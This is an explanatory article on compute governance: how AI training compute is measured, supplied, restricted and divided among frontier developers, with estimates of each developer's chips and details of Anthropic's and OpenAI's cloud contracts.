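# Compute governance and competition among frontier AI developers

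## Computing power as a means of governing AI

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power behind it. Companies train the most capable AI models by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a handful of suppliers make those chips. The chips give governments something physical to regulate in an industry whose other inputs are mostly information. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, the European Union places extra duties on developers of the largest models, and some company leaders now want limits on using AI to build its successors. These measures mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

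### What compute is, and why AI needs so much of it

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI. It can be measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, or as the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, though Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that large training runs achieve only 15 to 35 per cent of such hardware's peak. At 30 per cent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 more than ten thousand years, or a hundred thousand H100s about 39 days.

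Language models need so much computing power because of the way they learn. In pretraining, the first stage, a model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers according to how far off it was. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, dropping the minus sign, and averaging over the text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39; at one in two, the loss is about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between, which is four in the first case and two in the second.

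Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, data and model size. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. The curve is roughly a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about the same proportion, so each further reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Loss is a good guide only to performance on the training task. It is harder to forecast whether a model can pass a given exam or repair a given program, and such abilities sometimes appear abruptly.

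According to the figures Sastry and colleagues cite, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The amount of compute a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more.

Algorithmic efficiency also improves, meaning that it takes less compute to reach a given capability. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take an eighth of that two years from now. A law with a fixed FLOP threshold would then no longer cover some new models as capable as those it once covered, unless legislators kept lowering the threshold.

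### Where the compute goes

The cost of training a model usually means the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up roughly a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and related work, including smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, and training models that were never released.

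Developers also use compute to serve customers. Answering one question takes very little compute compared with training, but OpenAI has around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between R&D and inference (running trained models).

The newest use of compute is harder to classify. Developers now run AI agents internally to write code, launch experiments and read the results, sometimes for hours without human intervention. This is inference compute, because a trained model is running, but its purpose is research. AI-driven work took up about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An outsider who can see only that a chip is busy cannot tell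 whether it is serving a paying customer or running one of these agents.

Internal agents are also why people are now alarmed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that suggests how this loop might start. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training. But if even a modest part of such gains carried over, the same chips would train a better successor, which would then look for further gains.

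The term also has a stricter sense: an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that models cannot yet do this but could soon. If they do, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. If that is right, chips would become a more important point of control as the role of human researchers shrinks.

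### From machine tools to models

The supply chain begins with the companies that make chip-making equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Several Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron, supply other essential tools. Chip designers come next. In the 2023 figures that Sastry and colleagues use, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Designers mostly rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their chips, and TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips.

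Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these and smaller companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that most levels of the supply chain have only a few suppliers and that demand often exceeds supply.

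Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and projects that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026. It also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute. On that estimate, a rule that covered only those five would miss more than half of it.

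### Why compute is easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties, which compute has to a higher degree than data, algorithms or skilled people.

*Computing power can be detected.* A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and occupies a building the size of several football fields. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Facilities on this scale are hard to hide from satellites or power companies. It is harder to tell what they are used for, since most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Anthropic, writing about what a verified pause would need, calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A run can be concealed even when the building is visible, because establishing what the chips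 are doing requires access to the owner's records.

Computing power can be withheld. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another. Ideas lack both properties. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is easier to measure than research talent, which has no good unit, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. But the amount of compute is only a proxy for danger. Some specialised models, such as those for military use, may pose serious risks while using little compute.

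*Few companies supply it.* ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access cannot quickly replace them. This concentration is probably the least permanent of the four, because every restriction gives the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Limiting compute" can mean several quite different things, and they bind different people.

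Export controls deny chips to a rival. In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and put strict controls on the equipment and software for making them. Sellers bear the legal duty, but the controls affect every developer in the target country, however careful, while American developers carry on as before. A large part of the controls' appeal is that regulators need to know only where a chip goes, not what anyone does with it.

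Other rules apply to single training runs. A compute cap would forbid runs above a set number of FLOP. Legislators have so far preferred the milder compute threshold, which imposes duties such as reporting safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute (10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act). Sastry and colleagues also discuss a cap built into hardware, which would restrict the links between chips and so limit how many can work together on one run. These rules formally bind every company in the jurisdiction, but only the richest reach the limits. Critics of a related idea, licences for large-scale compute, fear that it would shut out newcomers and encourage the big developers to capture the regulator. A rule that covers only the final run also leaves out experiments, which together with related work made up nine-tenths of research and development spending on the OpenAI figures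 for 2024.

A cap on the share of compute that developers spend on research would limit their experiments. It would have to cover all frontier developers, or at least all those in one country, since a company that adopted it alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Data that could support such a rule is beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the allocation of compute as one of three public measures of pace, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

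However, capping research's share of compute is a weak limit while total compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, a doubling every six months. At that rate, if a rule cut research from half of a company's compute to a quarter, research compute would return to its old level within six months. Enforcement would also depend on someone inside the company separating research from serving customers, and internal agents would be hard to classify.

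Waiting periods restrict how developers use a new model, not how much compute they use. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (wording reproduced in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The chips stay busy in the meantime because, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, research continues with the best model already in use.

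For now the promise binds only one company. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes speed limits on self-improvement among its five principles for legislation, and such a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), described a variant that would bind only the company with the top-ranked model. That company would not use the model for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard does not favour slowing down, but said that people who do should want this scheme.

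### Danger and advantage

Assessing a restriction on computing power requires evidence on whether it reduces danger and on who gains a competitive advantage from it. Public debate tends to conflate these two questions.

A restriction reduces danger only if it gains time and somebody uses that time well. This is the reasoning behind pacing, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. People who share this aim disagree sharply about how much slowing is needed. Häggström considers 14 days almost indescribably inadequate and wants development to stop. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

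A developer's or country's advantage is its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Amodei proposes that the United States slow down while keeping its chip controls on China, to protect the lead that the slowdown would use up. Lifland replies that the American lead is far too short for the years-long slowdown he thinks necessary, so he wants a deal with China.

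A restriction can do well on safety and badly on competition, or the reverse. Chip controls might lengthen the American lead without making any American developer more careful. A two-week waiting period might make one company's research safer while letting a less careful competitor get closer to the lead.

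## Contracts and usage estimates: who holds the compute and who depends on whom

A limit on compute would constrain some developers more than others, because they have different amounts and obtain it on different terms. Several rent compute from companies they compete with. Outside estimates roughly indicate how much each developer has, while contracts show who supplies it and what the developer owes in return. Many of Anthropic's contracts became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market.

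### How much each developer has

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly the separate company xAI, now the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Epoch measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a developer's chips in rated peak speed. Under Epoch's model, each true figure has a 90 per cent chance of lying within the range shown.

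| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, multiplied by a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, multiplied by a guessed share |
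| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

The OpenAI estimate is the best founded. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch allows for rounding and for a one-in-ten chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, Epoch divides the power among Nvidia's models in proportion to recent sales, then calculates how many of each it could run. An H100 uses about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 uses about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as two and a half H100s, so the estimate depends a good deal on the mix of chips. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s. The two methods agree less well for 2024.

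Anthropic has disclosed nothing comparable, so Epoch starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in understating Anthropic's compute, but the spending figures suggest an even lower number. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42 per cent of what OpenAI paid, whereas by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could account for part of the gap, as could growth late in the year. Epoch also looked at individual sites and estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents.

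The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain because it is unclear how each company divides its chips internally. Epoch estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, of which 3.4 million were running. It assigns 46 per cent of the running chips to DeepMind, but considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch calls its estimate of the split "pretty rough". The range for SpaceX is narrow because, as a listed company, it has made specific statements about its data centres.

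These ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. Epoch AI is confident only that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth. All five figures count the chips a developer could use, including idle ones.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty in that figure, and in the estimate that the five developers together used under half, comes from not knowing how long chips wait between sale and use. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, and if it is six months, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11 per cent of the first total and 15 per cent of the second. The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the first total and 51 per cent of the second,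 although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Their combined share was therefore probably under half, but possibly not by much.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute may soon grow. In testimony, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch works through a case in which the two together start with 20 per cent of world compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. In that case, a rule that covered only the leading developers would reach far more of the world's compute than it would today.

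Companies can use compute they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google owning the most.

### The main contracts in late 2026

Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, by its amended filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, which is slightly less than the payments due that year. Anthropic can make those payments if its revenue keeps growing as it has.

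Three cloud companies hold contracts with Anthropic that set firm minimums. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up these minimums from the 2 November amendment to the filing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the contracts' end dates and exit terms from the original filing.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave | Supplier's recent or promised money for Anthropic |
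|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | $10.0 billion in 2026, up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | $5.0 billion in 2026, up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After such a breach, or in part if capacity never arrives | Up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025 |
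| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | – |

The $900.9 billion total is a poor guide to what Anthropic will pay. Anthropic owes the cloud minimums even if it leaves the chips idle, but it will not owe the full SpaceX sum if either side cancels early. Zinner points out that other amounts depend on what suppliers deliver and when. A dollar commitment also does not determine how many chips Anthropic will run, since prices and chip models change over a ten-year contract.

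Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the cloud companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. Rent over the five-year lease comes to $125.2 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Less is public about OpenAI, which confidentially filed its own paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Its main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that signed contracts worth $22 billion with OpenAI in 2025. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is five times OpenAI's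 total capacity at the end of 2025, though leasing a site is only an early step towards a working data centre. In November, a smaller company, TensorWave, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of chips over six years, made by Nvidia's main competitor, AMD (Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

OpenAI's overall plans have grown too. In February it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030, and a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from a wider definition. The July figure is a projection and doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's signed obligations.

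### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google sells Anthropic computing power, owns some of its shares, buys its models and competes with it through DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy from it and compete with it. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis by capefearadvisors, finds that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, in competition with OpenAI's direct sales. OpenAI used to receive a fifth of that revenue, but according to Epoch AI it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

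The same investors often back rival developers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia hardware. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's two main suppliers. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia promised it up to $10 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

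Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment returns to it as revenue and makes demand look stronger than it is. The sums in Anthropic's filing support a milder version of this criticism. Google's recent and promised investments total at most $30 billion, a quarter of what Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon's total $20 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Counting earlier investments would raise these proportions somewhat, but Anthropic must still get most of the money from customers or other investors.

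Broadcom's arrangement is closer to a true loop, because the chip company leases equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance the rent with notes of up to $42 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest compounds and that Anthropic does not pay it in cash as it falls due. At 9 per cent compounded yearly, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.54 billion after five years.

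As shareholders, these suppliers have less formal control over Anthropic than one would expect from the size of their investments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and Google's at just under 15 per cent, although each investor can waive its own cap. Any power the suppliers have over Anthropic comes mostly from the chips they provide and the terms of further finance.

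### How dependence affects rivalry

If demand jumped and chips ran short, Google would have to choose between DeepMind and its cloud customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. Even a fairly small shift would matter. If Google had moved 5 per cent of its running chips from Anthropic to DeepMind at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have lost about a seventh of its compute. Contracts protect capacity that Google has already promised, so the risk is mainly that Google would deliver late or turn down requests for more. The warning is not evidence that Google has ever put its own needs first, since companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. Google would also lose money by doing so, because it sells compute to Anthropic and owns shares in it.

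Cloud companies can also see how much capacity a developer orders and when, which Anthropic says "could inform their competitive strategies". A competitor might infer from an unusually large order that a new model is on the way.

Long commitments make compute cheaper but harder to give up. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already booked. If sales fell, that percentage would rise again. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Because Anthropic cannot leave its suppliers, it has a strong reason to keep its models good enough to sell, whatever its leaders think about the pace of AI development.

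Under a cap on research compute, a company with these commitments would still have to pay for its chips, so it would probably use them to serve more customers. The extra revenue could pay for more chips, so the cap might slow the company's research without stopping its growth. The companies with the most customers would find the cap easiest to bear.

Anthropic also depends on its suppliers for funding, which comes with conditions about compute and sales. Amazon's next $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. If a data centre opened six months late, Anthropic could be short of chips and still be waiting for the next instalment. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so that money could be delayed when Anthropic most needs it. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past.

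Exclusive contracts matter less than they once did. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, in addition to its existing suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But moving work between different chips takes specialised software, which Anthropic says took it "years of significant investment to build". A newcomer without such software is more tied to one supplier, even if its contract allows it to leave.

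### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied these partnerships when they were simpler. In January 2025 its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could limit other companies' access to compute, make it harder for developers to change supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors lacked. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

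The FTC staff described developers relying on one or two cloud companies each. Both developers now have many suppliers, but the dependence on equity and shared information remains, and the sums are far larger.

The OECD examines the whole supply chain and is concerned about foreclosure, in which a company shuts out rivals by using its control of something they need. For example, a supplier might bundle chips with other products so that a competitor could not sell its part separately. Partnerships are a particular problem for regulators because many lack the size or form that triggers a merger review, even when they tie two companies closely together. The OECD finds that authorities in its member countries have so far taken little enforcement action, though some investigations are under way. It suggests more flexible merger rules and public investment in compute, among other measures.

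It is hard to say how high the barrier to new developers is. A newcomer has no long revenue record to show lenders and no contracts signed at earlier prices, but the number of companies selling compute is growing. Reflection AI, a small model developer, rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month. This shows that a company with very rich backers can enter the market, which is a fairly weak form of open competition.

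Regulators who want more competition may also conflict with people who want to slow AI down. Cheaper compute for newcomers would mean more developers to bring into any agreement to slow development, and competition law may restrict such agreements.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and its compute could not grow that fast. In April it signed expansions of more than a gigawatt each with Amazon and Google, but that capacity arrives over several years. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of a second site. Colossus 1 alone was equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal left SpaceXAI with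 about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

Google and Anthropic are probably paying a large premium to get chips soon. Outsiders cannot calculate what Anthropic pays per chip at the second site because they do not know how much of it Anthropic rents, but a later SpaceX contract allows a better estimate. From October 2026 Google, the largest owner of AI compute, is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s and cost roughly $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour. In August 2025 three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100 per hour. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

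In the July to September quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half from the previous quarter, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The donation charges alone were larger than the loss, so compute was not the only cause. Anthropic would presumably also have earned less without the extra chips.

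The arrangement leaves Anthropic unusually exposed because its supplier is also a competitor. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. From early 2027 SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and could then take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity, perhaps when SpaceXAI needs it for a new model. It is unclear from the contract why SpaceX rented out chips its own AI unit could have used. SpaceX may have had more than it could use well, or it may have preferred the income.

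The new capacity clearly helped Anthropic serve more customers, but in 2026 people disagreed about whether a shortage of compute had also held back its new models. The prices Anthropic was willing to pay suggest that chips were scarce enough to affect its plans. It still had enough chips to train a model. Epoch estimates that a million H100 equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Anthropic more plausibly lacked the chips to offer a large new model to everyone who wanted it. Its compute spending does not show why a model was delayed, because spending would look much the same if the company had held the model back for safety reasons or because it was not good enough. Settling the question would take internal records of which launches were delayed and why.

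## Company disclosures: how developers divide their compute

A chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so every developer has to decide how much compute each use gets. Those decisions affect what the company learns. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. A team with few chips can still propose ideas but tests fewer of them, mostly at small scale.

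For years, outsiders learned how developers divided their compute mainly from leaked financial figures and employees who spoke to journalists. In September 2026, Anthropic published some of its own numbers.

### Competing uses

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, and suggests categories for doing so. One category is serving customers. Another is capabilities research, which covers experiments, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal agents that help with any of these. Research that does little to make models more capable, including some safety work, counts separately. Safeguard classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, and idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet switched on, each have their own category.

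Some compute belongs in two categories. If a company later trains on a customer's conversation, the chips that produced it both served that customer and generated data for the next model. Dean and Larsen would report this compute separately.

In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models and will not cut into it to serve customers. Epoch AI finds that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which fits Rao's account. However, that was before the surge in demand of early 2026, and Rao did not say how large the minimum is.

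Developers have a commercial reason to keep such a floor. According to the same summary, a new generation of models can be three times cheaper to serve than the one before, in which case the same customers would need a third of the chips. Customers also switch to a better model as soon as it appears. A developer that took chips from research to relieve a shortage might therefore face a worse shortage, or fewer customers, a year later.

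Commercial pressure also affects which research gets done. In the agenda for its in-house research institute, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that markets steer model improvement according to private return. It gives drug discovery and materials science as examples of neglected fields, where much of the benefit goes to people other than the investor.

Internal AI agents have added to the demand for chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding-agent compute a day. At $2 per chip-hour, $23,000 would rent about 480 H100s for 24 hours. A typical researcher presumably uses far less. The agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so some of this compute goes to failed attempts.

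Agents also increase the demand for other research compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers who use them are running more experiments. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If agents make experiments easier to write, the number of chips becomes a tighter limit on how many experiments the company can run, and deciding who gets the chips matters more.

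### Experiments and final training runs

The best-known breakdown of a frontier developer's compute is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which attributes only about a tenth of research and development spending to final training runs. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, they listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, the last of which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts.

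Epoch assumes that OpenAI spread this cost over two years, and so actually used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for R&D, or 74 per cent of the total. The assumption makes little difference, since R&D would be 69 per cent if OpenAI had counted the whole cost at once and 77 per cent if it had spread the cost over three years. A bigger weakness is that the investor documents included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. The total also probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

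To find the cost of final runs, Epoch estimated how much compute went into each model OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a cost of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $400 million near the middle of these ranges and about $1.2 billion at the top of all three, which is still less than a quarter of the R&D total. Even if GPT-4.5 cost twice what Epoch estimated, most of the R&D money would have gone to other things.

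Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. As a check, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
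| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent.

These shares measure spending, not the number of operations performed (FLOP). Chips are often idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final training run. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. A regulator would find that research takes up a larger share of compute when measured in chip-hours than when measured in operations.

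Denain and Wu also reason that if most of the cost of a model lies in finding out what works, a company that learns this from others can avoid much of that cost. It can read publications, study a competitor's model, or train on that model's output (distillation). Such a company should be able to use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and the uncertainty about Hailuo makes MiniMax a weak example.

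OpenAI's experiments seem to have become more important in 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection that the company's R&D compute would nearly double that year, to about $9 billion, yet estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could get more out of the later stages of training, but it had not yet learned how to use much more compute there, and Epoch thinks competition left it no time to learn. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Regulators enforcing a limit on the size of final runs would have measured a decline even though research compute was growing.

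OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew by four-fifths to $9 billion, but its share of the company's reported cloud bill fell from 74 per cent the year before to about 55 per cent of $16.3 billion. The share fell because spending on serving customers grew faster.

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to assess, because even the total compute each has to divide is uncertain.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

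Anthropic disclosed that safety research took about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company tracks the division of compute because it shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and how that changes. Anthropic also calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful in an agreement to slow down.

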